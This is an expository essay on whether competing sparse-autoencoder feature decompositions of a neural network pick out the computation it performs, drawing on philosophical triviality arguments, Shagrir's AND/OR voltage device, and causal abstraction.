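# Which of many valid decompositions counts as the computation a network performs

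## Networks, features and the question of which decomposition is the computation

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network gets from its inputs to its outputs. This is hard to see from the network itself, which is a long chain of arithmetic with millions or billions of constants, called weights. The weights are not chosen by hand; training adjusts them until the outputs are good enough. Researchers therefore try to break down the numbers inside the trained network into pieces that a person can understand, and to find how the pieces fit together.

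The same numbers can be decomposed in more than one way, and several of these decompositions can match the network equally well. When they do, it is unclear whether one of them is the computation the network performs and the others are only convenient descriptions of it.

### Layers, activations and directions

A network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, and usually passes each sum through a simple function such as the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The list a layer outputs for a given input is its activation. An activation with d entries is a vector x, or a point in d-dimensional space. In language models, d ranges from several hundred to many thousands.

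A direction in this space amounts to a way of weighing the entries. Multiply each entry of x by the matching entry of the direction, add up the products, and the total measures how far x lies along it. Much of the field works on the hypothesis that networks represent features, meaning properties of the input such as "this text is French", in just this way: the more strongly the property is present, the further the activation lies along the feature's direction. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, accordingly wrote an activation as a sum,

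x = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …,

where wᵢ is the direction for feature i and fᵢ is the value of that feature on the input at hand.

The definition of a feature is less clear than the formula suggests. Elhage and colleagues considered counting any function of the input as a feature, but then "cat plus car" would qualify, and it looks like a mixture of two features. They also didn't want to require that people understand the property, since a network might detect a chemical structure that no chemist has noticed. They settled for properties that any large enough network would represent with a dedicated neuron, and admitted that this definition is slightly circular.

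A neuron is the simplest kind of direction, a single entry in the list of a layer's activations. Elhage and colleagues use the word "neuron" only for layers where something makes the individual entries special, typically a ReLU applied to each entry separately. Other layers have no preferred axes. For example, we can change every entry of the vectors that represent words at a language model's input by multiplying them by an invertible matrix, and the model will behave exactly as before if we undo the multiplication in the next weights.

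Labelling neurons one by one mostly fails in large language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Such neurons are called "polysemantic". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a rotation alone can produce them. If two features each have their own neuron and both feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features. No information is lost, and reversing the rotation gives each feature its own neuron again. The other cause is that a network represents more features than it has neurons, which no rotation can fix.

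### More features than dimensions

A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions at *nearly* right angles grows exponentially with d. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use these extra directions to store more features than the layer has dimensions. Because the directions overlap, reading along one also picks up a little of the others, which is called interference. Interference stays low as long as features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs, because overlapping features then rarely occur together.

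Shi and colleagues work out the smallest possible case, two features stored in a single number. Each feature is 0 or 1 and is active independently with probability p, and only the difference, h = f₁ − f₂, is stored. A reader can recover the features by taking the positive part of h as f₁ and the positive part of −h as f₂. This is correct unless both features are active, which happens with probability p². In that case h is zero and the reader returns 0 for both. The share of each feature's variance that the reader recovers is 1 − p/(1 − p), or about 99 percent for features active one time in a hundred. A reader restricted to linear formulas recovers half, however rare the features are. What an activation contains therefore depends on what kind of reader is allowed.

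Training can produce such arrangements on its own. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When features were absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. They say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. But if large networks do anything similar, no set of d axes can serve as the list of parts, because there are more than d parts.

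### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse dictionary is a list of that kind: a large set of directions such that each activation is approximately a weighted sum of a few of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns such a dictionary from a great many activations of another network. It has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of weights z, and the decoder uses z to rebuild x:

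z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x ≈ Dz

Here x is the activation, with d entries. D is a matrix with d rows and m columns, where m is usually much larger than d, and each column Dⱼ is one direction in the dictionary. The list z has m non-negative entries, nearly all of them zero. E and b are the encoder's learned weights and offsets. Practical SAEs also add a constant vector to Dz, which drops out if x is measured from a suitable origin. Written out, the second line is x ≈ z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + … + zₘDₘ. A latent is one learned unit of the SAE, with its direction and its value on each input. Shi and colleagues prefer this word to "feature" because it doesn't assume that the unit matches a feature of the network, which is what one would like to find out.

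Training has to trade two aims against each other. In the standard version, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, it minimises

‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the entries of z multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher picks, so every active latent adds to the loss. Researchers hold the columns of D at length one, since otherwise training could shrink the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by lengthening the columns and scaling z down to match. Gao and colleagues prefer a more direct rule, TopK, under which the encoder keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the others to zero. This makes the penalty unnecessary, so training minimises only the reconstruction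 error. They used TopK to train an SAE with 16 million latents on activations of GPT-4.

Neither version depends on what the network's later layers do with x. Fully achieving the two aims, accurate reconstruction and sparsity, also does not guarantee insight. Gao and colleagues observe that an infinitely wide dictionary with a single active latent per input could place a direction at every point of the space. This dictionary would reconstruct every input perfectly and be as sparse as possible, but it would explain nothing.

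### Circuits and interventions

A dictionary gives parts at one layer. A claim about how parts work together is a claim about a circuit. *Zoom In*, an early essay on the subject, defines a circuit as a computational subgraph of the network, made up of a set of features and the weights that connect them. For example, one might propose that a few units that detect accents and common short words feed a later unit for French, and that this subgraph explains why the model continues in French.

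Researchers test such a proposal by setting an internal variable to a value of their choosing and letting the rest of the network run. They can set it to zero (ablation), increase it (steering), or copy in the value it took on another input (patching). Observation alone is not enough, because the unit for French may track the language of the text even if nothing later in the network depends on it. If the model continues in French with the unit set to zero, the unit was at most one of several contributors and may have contributed nothing.

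### One activation, two lists of parts

Suppose a layer has two dimensions, and the first entry of its activation is 1 for red things and the second is 1 for squares. A red circle gives the activation (1,0), a blue square (0,1), a blue circle (0,0) and a red square (1,1). Anthropic's *Distributed Representations* takes its coloured shapes from a 1989 paper by Thorpe. Two dictionaries rebuild the red square as follows, with the new direction (1,1) divided by √2 to give it length one.

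| Dictionary | How it rebuilds (1,1) | Active latents | Sum of z | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "red" = (1,0), "square" = (0,1) | 1 × "red" + 1 × "square" | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| the same two, plus "red square" = (1,1)/√2 | √2 × "red square" | 1 | about 1.41 | 0 |

Both decompositions of the activation (1,1) are exact, though one has two parts, "red" and "square", and the other has only "red square". The larger dictionary also permits infinitely many mixtures. For any number a between 0 and 1, the weights a on "red", a on "square" and (1 − a)√2 on "red square" add up to (1,1). Only the sparsity penalty singles out the compound latent, and that penalty comes from the SAE's training rather than from the network.

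The choice of dictionary affects what ablation experiments show. With the first dictionary, ablating "red" from the red square's activation gives (0,1), a square of some other colour, and a researcher can see how the later layers respond. With the second, "red" is already zero on this input, so ablating it changes nothing, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that redness plays no part in how the network treats red squares. Ablating "red square" instead gives (0,0), which removes the shape along with the colour.

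Many researchers hoped SAEs would find what *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls canonical units, which are unique, complete (leaving nothing out) and atomic (not divisible into smaller units). "Red square" is a poor candidate for an atomic unit if "red" and "square" are the real units, but we cannot tell from the activation (1,1) whether they are.

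### Contained, used, computed

The later layers might determine which decomposition counts as the computation. Two networks could share this layer, with identical activations, but differ in the next. In the first network, the next layer has one neuron that reads only the first entry, to identify the colour, and another that reads only the second, to identify the shape. In the second network, the next layer has a single neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 for a red square and 0 for the three other objects. A method that uses only the shared activations must return the same dictionary for both networks, even though the first uses colour and shape separately and the second responds only to their conjunction.

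*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at the research organisation Apollo Research, makes this distinction between features of the activations and features of the model. In the discussion beneath the post, its authors grant that SAEs do not always learn compound features like "red square". But they claim that the activations of a single layer cannot show which features the network uses, because the representation it uses need not be the sparsest one available.

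Two networks can use the same information but process it differently. A third network also computes whether the object is a red square. It first computes u = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which is 1 only for red objects that are not square, and then outputs x₁ − u. It uses the same two entries as the neuron above and gives the same output for all four objects, but its algorithm is different. The single neuron adds up the properties and checks that there are two, while the third network starts with whether the object is red and subtracts the cases where it isn't square. We can see the difference by intervening. If we set the activation to (½, ½), which no object produces, the single neuron outputs 0 and the third network outputs ½. If we give the third network a red circle and hold u at zero, its output changes from 0 to 1, wrongly classifying the circle as a red square, whereas this intervention can't be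 done on the single neuron because it has no u.

People often conflate what a network's activations contain, what the network uses, and what algorithm it carries out. Shi and colleagues make finer distinctions, with six levels of claim. The lowest is that some decoder can read a property from the activation. Higher-level claims say that intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the supposed pathway, and the highest level requires an account that correctly predicts the effects of interventions it was never fitted to. Success at one level does not guarantee success at another. A reconstruction can replace the activation and leave the network's behaviour intact without reproducing the original computation, so "faithful" means very little unless the writer names the test.

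One commenter on the Apollo post saw little harm in a dictionary that finds the right features but divides them differently from the network, since the network's own version may be recoverable from its later computation. The authors replied that the same defence would work for the raw neurons, which reproduce every activation exactly, and that recovering the network's version is the whole job of a decomposition. The commenter then called the choice between "red square" and separate "red" and "square" features moot, arguing that the network has its own language and the researcher's job is to translate it into concepts people understand, which raw neurons mostly fail to supply. The commenter added that anyone who wants to know what redness does downstream can look at the effects of "red square" and "red circle" together. This answers the comparison with neurons, but it gives up the authors'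 goal of finding the network's own parts and allows several good translations, each for its own purpose.

### The question

Suppose that several decompositions of the same network, over the same range of inputs, pass all of a given set of tests equally well but list different parts. The tests might require that a decomposition rebuild the activations to within a given error, that replacing the original activations with the rebuilt ones preserve the outputs, and that the decomposition predict the results of certain interventions. Is one of these decompositions the computation that the network performs, and if so, what fact makes it so?

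Two decompositions that list the same features in a different order count as the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, note that shuffling an SAE's latents gives weights that look quite different but contain the same features. The difference matters when no reordering turns one list into the other, as with the red square. Separately trained SAEs also differ in this way.

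The answer matters to people who inspect AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Some of them hope to go through a complete list of a model's features and confirm, for example, that the model will never lie. Paulo and Belrose remark that such hopes seem to presuppose a unique, objective decomposition. Without one, an inspector who finds no latent for deception cannot tell whether its absence is due to the model or to the dictionary used to decompose it.

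There may be a criterion for choosing among valid decompositions. The network's causal structure is an obvious candidate, and others have proposed the brevity of the description or its success in predicting behaviour on new inputs. It is also possible that no such criterion exists and the choice is one of convenience. Long before SAEs, philosophers faced a more extreme version of this problem in triviality arguments, which are meant to show that nearly every physical system performs nearly every computation if the standard for performing one is loose enough.

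## When a physical system implements a computation

Mathematicians define a computation as an abstract object. It can be just a list of states and a table of rules, and it need never run on anything. Philosophers call the relation between a computation and a physical thing that carries it out "implementation". A pocket calculator implements addition, while most people would think a stone implements nothing of interest. Philosophers still disagree about what explains the difference.

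Most of the debate concerns finite-state automata. A finite-state automaton is a finite set of states with rules for moving from one state to the next. The simplest kind has no inputs, so the current state alone determines the next one. For example, an automaton with the states A and B and the rules A → B and B → A alternates between the two forever.

### The simple mapping account

The natural first thought is that a physical system implements an automaton when its physical changes mirror the automaton's rules. Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Computation in Context*, gives a careful statement of this view, known as the simple mapping account. A system P implements an automaton M if there is some way of grouping P's detailed physical states into types, and some function f from those types to the states of M, such that:

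whenever P is in type p, with f(p) = m, and M has the rule m → m′, P next goes into a type p′ with f(p′) = m′.

The account doesn't depend on materials, so brass gears and silicon chips can implement the same automaton. It also seems to make implementation objective. Sprevak (2012) points out in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation* that whether a suitable mapping exists doesn't depend on anyone's interests or judgements. But suitable mappings are very easy to find, which is a problem for the account.

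The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed how easy this is in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). A rock's microscopic state keeps changing, so over four successive moments it passes through the physical states s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄. We can define a as being in s₁ or s₃, and b as being in s₂ or s₄. If we then map a to A and b to B, the rock has run the automaton above.

| Moment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
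|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical state | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ |
| Grouped state | a | b | a | b |
| Automaton | A | B | A | B |

The main physical assumption is that the rock never returns to exactly the same state. If s₃ were the same as s₂, one physical state would have to count as both A and B. Putnam defended the assumption by noting that every ordinary object receives electromagnetic and gravitational signals from natural clocks. To make the rock run A, B, C, C instead, we map s₁ to A, s₂ to B, and both s₃ and s₄ to C. The same method works for any inputless automaton over any period of time, so on the simple mapping account nearly everything implements every such automaton.

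It is hard to defend the objection, which is many people's first reaction, that "s₁ or s₃" isn't a real physical state. Sprevak observes that a rock's thermal energy also groups together a great many unconnected microscopic conditions, and that the states of an ordinary PC group together electrical signals in different components at different locations. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, declined to rely on the objection because he knew of no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could support it.

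John Searle reached a similar conclusion in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) with a less technical argument. He wrote that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program, and that a big enough wall would run any program. Searle didn't specify the pattern, and a sceptic could fairly ask for it. Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, reports that the philosopher Jack Copeland later proved a version of the claim, assuming that the machine's registers may occupy different parts of the wall at different times.

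Putnam and Searle were attacking theories on which having a mind means implementing the right program. If walls implement every program, these theories imply that walls have minds. But the same view of implementation would also undermine ordinary explanations. Curtis-Trudel gives the example of a laptop whose sorting time grows with the square of the length of the list. We explain this by saying that it runs selection sort, and that mergesort would have been faster. If the laptop implements every algorithm, it implements mergesort too, so we can no longer explain its sorting time by saying that it runs selection sort.

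### Chalmers's three requirements

Chalmers kept the idea that implementation is a kind of mirroring but required more of the physical system. An automaton's rules are conditional: *if* it is in state A, it goes to state B. Putnam's rock went from a to b on one occasion, but Chalmers requires that the system would go into b however it came to be in a.

The rock fails this requirement in two ways. First, if its surroundings had been slightly different, it might have been in neither s₂ nor s₄ at the second moment. Second, an automaton can have rules that a particular run never uses. Suppose ours also has a state C, with the rule C → A. Putnam's construction matches no physical state to C, so nothing about the rock makes it true that it would have gone from C to A. The rock matches only one run of the automaton, which computer scientists call a trace.

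Putnam argued that the rock's being in state a determines its move to state b, given the physical conditions at its boundary. But his argument uses the boundary conditions during the later interval as well as the earlier one. Chalmers finds this no more interesting than observing that if we fix the next physical state, the next physical state is fixed.

Chalmers himself showed that the appeal to counterfactuals does not settle the matter, although many philosophers thought it did. Suppose the system contains a clock, a part that steps reliably through a sequence of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, a part that can take any of many positions and stays where it is put. Both are easy to provide, since marks on a rock can serve as a dial and an attached wristwatch can serve as a clock. We can then label the combinations of clock state and dial position as follows.

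| | Clock 1 | Clock 2 | Clock 3 | Clock 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial 2 | C | A | B | A |

Each step to the right obeys the rules A → B, B → A and C → A. On the actual run, the dial was at 1 and the system never entered C. If the dial had started at 2, the system would have gone from C to A, as the automaton requires. Because the clock is reliable, small disturbances make no difference. The same method shows that every system with a clock and a dial implements every inputless automaton, although more complicated automata may need more rows and the clock must not run out.

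Chalmers concluded that the problem lies with inputless automata. Their states form lines that lead into loops, which is too little structure to describe a mind or a useful program. He therefore turned to automata with inputs, in which the current state and input together determine the next state and the output, so one state can have several successors. To implement such an automaton, a system must respond correctly to every input it might have received. The rock with a watch fails this requirement because it goes through the same sequence of states whatever the input.

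Putnam had anticipated the move to inputs and made a weaker claim, that any system with the right outward behaviour implements every automaton with that behaviour. Chalmers found that this is nearly true. Suppose we add an input recorder, a memory that enters a different physical state for every possible history of inputs. Each history determines which state the automaton should have reached, so we can label each memory state with the corresponding automaton state. For example, one machine might output zero whatever it receives, while another works out whether its input is prime and then outputs zero either way. If we add a dial and an input recorder to the first machine, it implements the second. The first machine still does none of the arithmetic, and we do all of it when we write the labels. Chalmers called the result counterintuitive and accepted it.

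In a combinatorial state automaton, a state is a list of entries, [S¹, S², …, Sⁿ], and each entry has its own rule, which may depend on the other entries and on the input. Chalmers's last requirement is that an implementation have a separate physical part for each entry, and he stipulated that each part occupy its own region of space. The parts must also make the right transition from every combination of values they could take.

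This rules out the recorder, at least in practice. Suppose a system has three parts and each records the inputs it receives. If the automaton's rule for the first entry depends on the second, then changing the second part should change what the first part does next. It doesn't, because the first part has no record of the second. Having every part record the complete state of all three would fix this, but each record would then at least triple in length at every step. After 100 steps it would be at least 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original length. Chalmers thought that even such an impossibly large system should not count as an implementation. He suggested requiring a uniform mechanism behind each rule, or requiring the recorded material to be causally relevant, but did not work out either idea.

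### Objections to the requirements

Sprevak argues that this reply depends almost entirely on the requirement that the parts be independent. A list of numbers is easy to encode as a single number, for instance by turning [S¹, S²] into 2 to the power S¹ times 3 to the power S². This converts a combinatorial automaton into an ordinary one with the same states and transitions. If the two descriptions require different things of a physical system, the only possible reason is that the list's entries must correspond to independent parts.

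Parts can be independent without occupying separate regions of space. AM radio signals at different frequencies occupy the same space, and in a mercury delay line, an early form of computer memory, many pulses travelled through one stretch of liquid and were distinguished by their timing. Chalmers had already noticed that virtual memory poses a similar problem for the spatial condition, because the place that stores a given value can change. The condition would also stop features in a neural network from counting as components if they are overlapping directions, as in the toy models of superposition, because such features share neurons.

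Sprevak also argues that separate regions are not sufficient. Several touching regions of a rock are each a physical system, so by Putnam's argument each can be mapped to any automaton, and we can treat whatever happens at their shared borders as their inputs and outputs. The rock as a whole then goes through any sequence of lists we like. He adds that giving these transitions counterfactual force "is not hard", but he doesn't show how, and this looks like the hard part. Each region would have to respond correctly to every combination of its neighbours' states, which is the requirement that made the records grow out of control, so the radio and the delay line are better objections.

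Another objection is that combinatorial automata omit important distinctions. A Turing machine has a tape, which holds data, and a head, which controls what happens to the data. When the machine is redescribed as a combinatorial automaton, both become entries in one long list. Sprevak accepts that a device can satisfy both descriptions but denies that they describe the same method of computing.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, asks why unused transitions should matter. He starts with one of Alan Turing's machines, a wheel that turns a third of a circle every second unless a brake is on. The wheel's next position depends on the brake, so its rules branch. Fixing the brake's setting for the whole run removes the branching and leaves a single sequence of states that Putnam's method can match.

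Suppose a robot looks steadily at a red square and has a vivid experience of red because of the program it runs. We could delete the branches of the program that this input never triggers, one at a time, until only a fixed sequence of steps is left. It is hard to believe that removing code that wasn't running would make the experience fade. So if the original robot has the experience, the stripped-down robot has it too, and so does a rock whose states match that run. Bishop concludes that computation can't give rise to experience, because if it did, everything would have experience.

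The argument is about experience, so one can accept all of it and still keep the counterfactual requirement. The two robots still differ as computing devices, because when shown a blue square, the original reports blue and the clockwork one still reports red. That difference matters to someone who wants to know what a program does rather than what it feels like to run it.

Another reply to the triviality arguments relies on counting. A device with ten internal states and two possible inputs has twenty pairs of state and input, each with ten candidates for the next state, so there are 10²⁰ possible transition tables. A particular device, with its wiring fixed, matches at most about 3.6 million of these, one for each way of naming its ten states, and they all describe the same automaton. The device may also implement some smaller automata, but only if the states we merge behave alike. The counterfactual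 requirement therefore excludes all but a tiny fraction of the automata that the same parts could implement if rewired.

The input recorder is no exception. It can implement every small automaton with the right outward behaviour, but only because it has a vast number of states, and it implements hardly any of the automata of its own size. Even a minute fraction can still be a large number of automata, so this limit does not give a single answer to what a system computes.

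### One device, two gates

Putnam and Searle raised the threat of unlimited triviality, in which every physical system implements every computation. Limited multiplicity is the much weaker claim that some systems implement more than one computation. Chalmers did not find this alarming, since one computer can run several programs at once and every physical system implements the automaton with a single state. Which description we use may depend on our purposes, but each is objectively true or false of the system.

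In *Computation, implementation, cognition* (2012), Shagrir argued that theories of implementation that escape Putnam's conclusion are still consistent with a weaker result of the same kind. In his later book, he describes an electrical device with two inputs and one output, each of which can be low (0–3 volts), middle (4–6 volts) or high (7–10 volts). The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise.

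| | Second input low | Second input middle | Second input high |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input low | low | middle | middle |
| First input middle | middle | middle | middle |
| First input high | middle | middle | high |

If we count high as 1 and the other two bands as 0, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the device is an AND gate. If we instead count low as 0 and the other two as 1, the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0, so the device is an OR gate. For example, when the inputs are middle and high, the output is middle, which means "0 and 1 give 0" on the AND reading and "1 and 1 give 1" on the OR reading.

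Each of Shagrir's two readings groups neighbouring voltages, uses the same grouping for inputs and outputs, and holds for every pair of inputs the device could receive. The inputs also cause the output. For these reasons, neither reading resembles Putnam's trick. Swapping the labels 0 and 1 throughout turns any AND gate into an OR gate, but Shagrir's readings differ in more than labels because they draw the line between 0 and 1 at different voltages.

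The ambiguity remains in larger machines. A second device gives a high output if exactly one input is high, a low output if both are low, and a middle output otherwise. When only high counts as 1, this is an exclusive-or gate, which outputs 1 if its inputs differ. Together with the AND gate, it adds two binary digits, giving 10 for 1 plus 1. When middle also counts as 1, both devices are OR gates, and they give 11 when both inputs are 1. Shagrir argues that for any combinatorial automaton, one could build a system that implements both it and another automaton of the same size, though he doesn't claim that many existing systems are like this.

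The ambiguity would remain even if the function were agreed on. Another of his devices has a low output if either input is low, a high output if both are high, and a middle output otherwise. It is an AND gate under both groupings. But when both inputs are middle, it takes 0 and 0 to 0 under one grouping and 1 and 1 to 1 under the other, so its computational state depends on the grouping.

*Implementation, individuation, and triviality in computational theories* (2022) argues that philosophers have confused two kinds of triviality, one in the relation of implementation and one in the conditions that individuate computations. The voltage device is an example of the second. Shagrir accepts that it implements both AND and OR, and asks which of them should count as what the device computes.

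### Ways of choosing between AND and OR

Shagrir's own answer is that content, meaning what the device's states represent, determines which computation it performs. If the device is part of a sensor in which a low output stands for apples, and middle and high outputs both stand for oranges, it computes OR, because OR groups the voltages in the same way as their contents do. In another setting, where low and middle stand for the same thing, it would compute AND, although its electrical behaviour hasn't changed. The specific contents don't matter, only which voltages share one, so the computation would stay the same if the states represented colours instead of fruit.

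The most serious objection to this is that it is circular. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists hope to use the brain's computations to explain how brain states come to represent things. They can't do that if we need representation to say which computations the brain performs. Shagrir replies that content might have its own naturalistic explanation, which is fair, but the reply depends on someone supplying that explanation. The circularity is especially serious in interpretability, because researchers decompose a network's activations to find out what they represent.

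Gualtiero Piccinini, who defends a mechanistic account of computation, agrees that something outside the device must determine which computation it performs, but thinks the device's function in a larger mechanism is enough. Suppose the output drives an arm that moves only when the voltage is high. Low and middle voltages then have the same effect, so the device is an AND gate, and we needn't ask what anything represents. By the same reasoning, we would look at a network's next layer to find out whether it uses "red" and "square" separately.

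But the arm may also have three responses: none for low, a medium movement for middle and a large one for high. We then have to decide whether a medium movement counts as moving, which is the original choice again. We could look further, at what the arm reaches, but a large movement might reach all apples and a medium one only small apples. Shagrir doesn't show that this must go on forever, and he allows that a wide enough view of the device's function might settle every case. He also describes a case where function and content conflict, because middle and high both represent oranges but only high moves the arm. He says we need the OR reading to explain how the device sorts fruit. That seems right, but we need AND to explain the arm, which suggests that the answer depends partly on what we want to explain.

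A more radical response is to look for a single computation behind both readings instead of choosing between them. This computation has to be finer than either gate. AND groups the low band with the middle and OR groups the middle with the high, so any grouping coarse enough to respect both would merge all three bands and leave nothing to compute. The obvious candidate is the three-valued table, from which both gates follow by merging bands. Joe Dewhurst and Dimitri Coelho Mollo defend versions of this view. On their account, the device has one computational identity, which doesn't depend on content, and AND and OR are merely logical functions it can carry out.

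Shagrir objects that hardly any two devices would then compute the same thing. An ordinary two-band AND gate would differ computationally from a three-band device that does the same job. If we later found that the three-band device also responded differently to 0–1 volt and 1.5–3 volts, we would have to revise our view of what it computes. Coelho Mollo accepts this consequence for gates with different numbers of stable states, since the device with more states can do more. Dewhurst concedes that in the extreme case perhaps no two systems are computationally equivalent, and regards this as a serious problem. For a neural network, the finest description would be its complete arithmetic, which researchers already have and are trying to explain.

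Michael Rescorla doubts that implementation can be defined. In *Computational Implementation* (2016) he treats physical realisation as a primitive concept, one that we can clarify without defining it in other terms. He notes that cause, person and knowledge are also hard to define, and he sees no reason to expect this concept to be different. The main reason to be dissatisfied with this view, which Sprevak gives, is that implementation hardly seems as basic as the particles and forces of physics, so some other facts ought to make it true that a system implements a computation. Calling the concept primitive doesn't identify those facts, and by itself it gives us no test for whether the device is an AND gate.

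Curtis-Trudel is willing to grant that every sufficiently complex system implements every computation, but denies that this makes computation trivial. In an example he borrows from Gottlob Frege, the same pile of cards is fifty-two if we count cards and one if we count packs, and we could get many other numbers by counting other things. This doesn't make counting trivial, because the question "how many?" is always about some kind of thing. Likewise, a system computes something only relative to a labelling scheme, a way of regarding its physical states as computational ones, and the context of enquiry supplies the scheme. The same device can compute AND relative to one scheme and OR relative to another, so the two descriptions don't conflict.

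This works well when the context supplies a labelling scheme, as when a person counting cards already knows what a card is. Curtis-Trudel argues that there can be good, non-arbitrary grounds for preferring one scheme. But a researcher who asks which features a network uses is asking for the scheme itself, so they can't take it from the context of the question.

Finally, one can accept liberal mapping and use practice to choose among the readings. Schweizer holds that hardware we design and build performs genuine computations in an obvious and indispensable sense. If an engineer made the three-band device to serve as an AND gate, AND is the reading that matters for that purpose, however many others exist. But this answer requires a designer. People design a neural network's layers and training procedure, but nobody specifies the features that training produces, so there is no design to consult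 for them.

### Dictionaries, rocks and gates

Competing feature decompositions are usually more like the voltage device than Putnam's rock. Putnam chooses his grouping to fit a run he already knows, and it gives no information about other runs. A sparse dictionary has fixed directions and applies to activations it wasn't trained on. Two dictionaries can divide the same activations differently, one into "red" and "square" and the other into "red square", much as the same voltages can be read as AND or OR. Researchers can test either dictionary by intervening on the network.

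Both readings of the voltage device are exact, and the three-valued table shows how they are related. But sparse autoencoders trained on a network usually leave part of each activation unexplained, and two of them may leave out different parts.

The more freedom an author has in choosing a decomposition, the closer it comes to the rock example. The previous section's infinitely wide dictionary, with a direction for every possible activation, is already close, because it can fit any activations. Some philosophers would restrict this freedom by requiring simple mappings. A recent theorem shows that, without some restriction, Putnam's conclusion extends to neural networks even when the mapping must also hold under interventions.

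## Implementation as causal abstraction

We can compute 2x + 2 by doubling x and then adding two, or by adding one to x and then doubling the sum. Morrison (2024), in *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, uses this pair to ask what it would take for a neural network to follow one procedure and not the other. The procedures give the same output for every input and differ only in their intermediate value, so inputs and outputs alone can't show which one a network follows.

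| Input x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway value, doubling first | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Halfway value, adding first | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Output of both | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |

On the standard view, which Morrison describes and then rejects, a network implements an algorithm when it has parts that correspond to the algorithm's steps. The theory of causal abstraction turns this view into a definition by requiring that the parts respond to interventions as the steps do. For example, if we set the halfway value to 5, the algorithm that doubles first outputs 7, and the one that adds first outputs 10.

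### Matching interventions

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) starts from causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of others. To run the model, we start with the variables that depend on no others and work forward until every variable has a value. Run(M) is the full list of values for a model M. A hard intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged.

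Their example comes from a task that psychologists give to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to decide whether the relation within the first pair, same or different, is also the relation within the second. Two circles and two stars count as a yes, and so do a circle with a star and a moon with a sun. Two circles followed by a star and a moon count as a no. A natural algorithm for the task is the circuit M, in which every variable is 0 or 1 and A₁ to A₄ are the four objects:

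B₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, otherwise 0

B₂ = 1 if A₃ = A₄, otherwise 0

C = 1 if B₁ = B₂, otherwise 0

Engineers call each of these steps an XNOR gate. For the input (1,1,0,0), both pairs match, so B₁, B₂ and C are all 1. If we set B₁ to 0 by hand, C becomes 0, as if the first pair had differed.

Now take a detailed model L, such as a network, and a simpler model H, such as M. Suppose a function τ converts each complete state of L into a state of H, and a function ω pairs interventions on L with interventions on H. Together they are an exact transformation if

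τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers, where Lᵢ is the model L after the intervention. In other words, it makes no difference whether we intervene on the network and convert the result, or convert the intervention and carry it out on the algorithm.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that an exact transformation doesn't by itself locate the algorithm's variables in the network. A constructive abstraction locates them by sorting the network's variables into separate groups, one for each variable of the algorithm, possibly leaving some out. Each group has a rule for computing the corresponding algorithm variable's value from the group's values, and interventions set whole groups at once. If the result is an exact transformation, the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network.

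Geiger and colleagues build a small network by hand to show this. Its first hidden layer has four units:

ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁), ReLU(x₃ − x₄), ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

When x₁ and x₂ are equal, the first two units are both zero. When they differ, exactly one of the two units is 1. We group these units under B₁ and read B₁ as 1 when both are zero, and we do the same with the other two units for B₂. A second hidden layer of four units, which we leave out of the grouping, makes the network's output positive only if exactly one of B₁ and B₂ is 1, so we read C as 1 when the output is zero. Suppose the input is (1,1,0,0) and we set the first unit to 1. B₁ now reads 0, the output turns positive and C reads 0, just as C becomes 0 in M when we set B₁ to 0.

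By this definition, the two ways of computing 2x + 2 are the same computation. The reading rule can be any function, so if a unit holds 2x, we can halve its value and add one to get x + 1. Setting the unit to 5 then counts as setting x + 1 to 3.5, and both descriptions give an output of 7. The two intermediate values differ only in scale and zero point, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

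### One circuit described in two ways

Trained networks rarely have such tidy groups. Geiger and colleagues report that, in earlier work on a network trained for the same-or-different task, researchers found no set of neurons that served as B₁ or B₂. They did find both after rotating the activation space of a hidden layer. A definition of implementation for real networks therefore has to allow some re-description of the activations before they are grouped.

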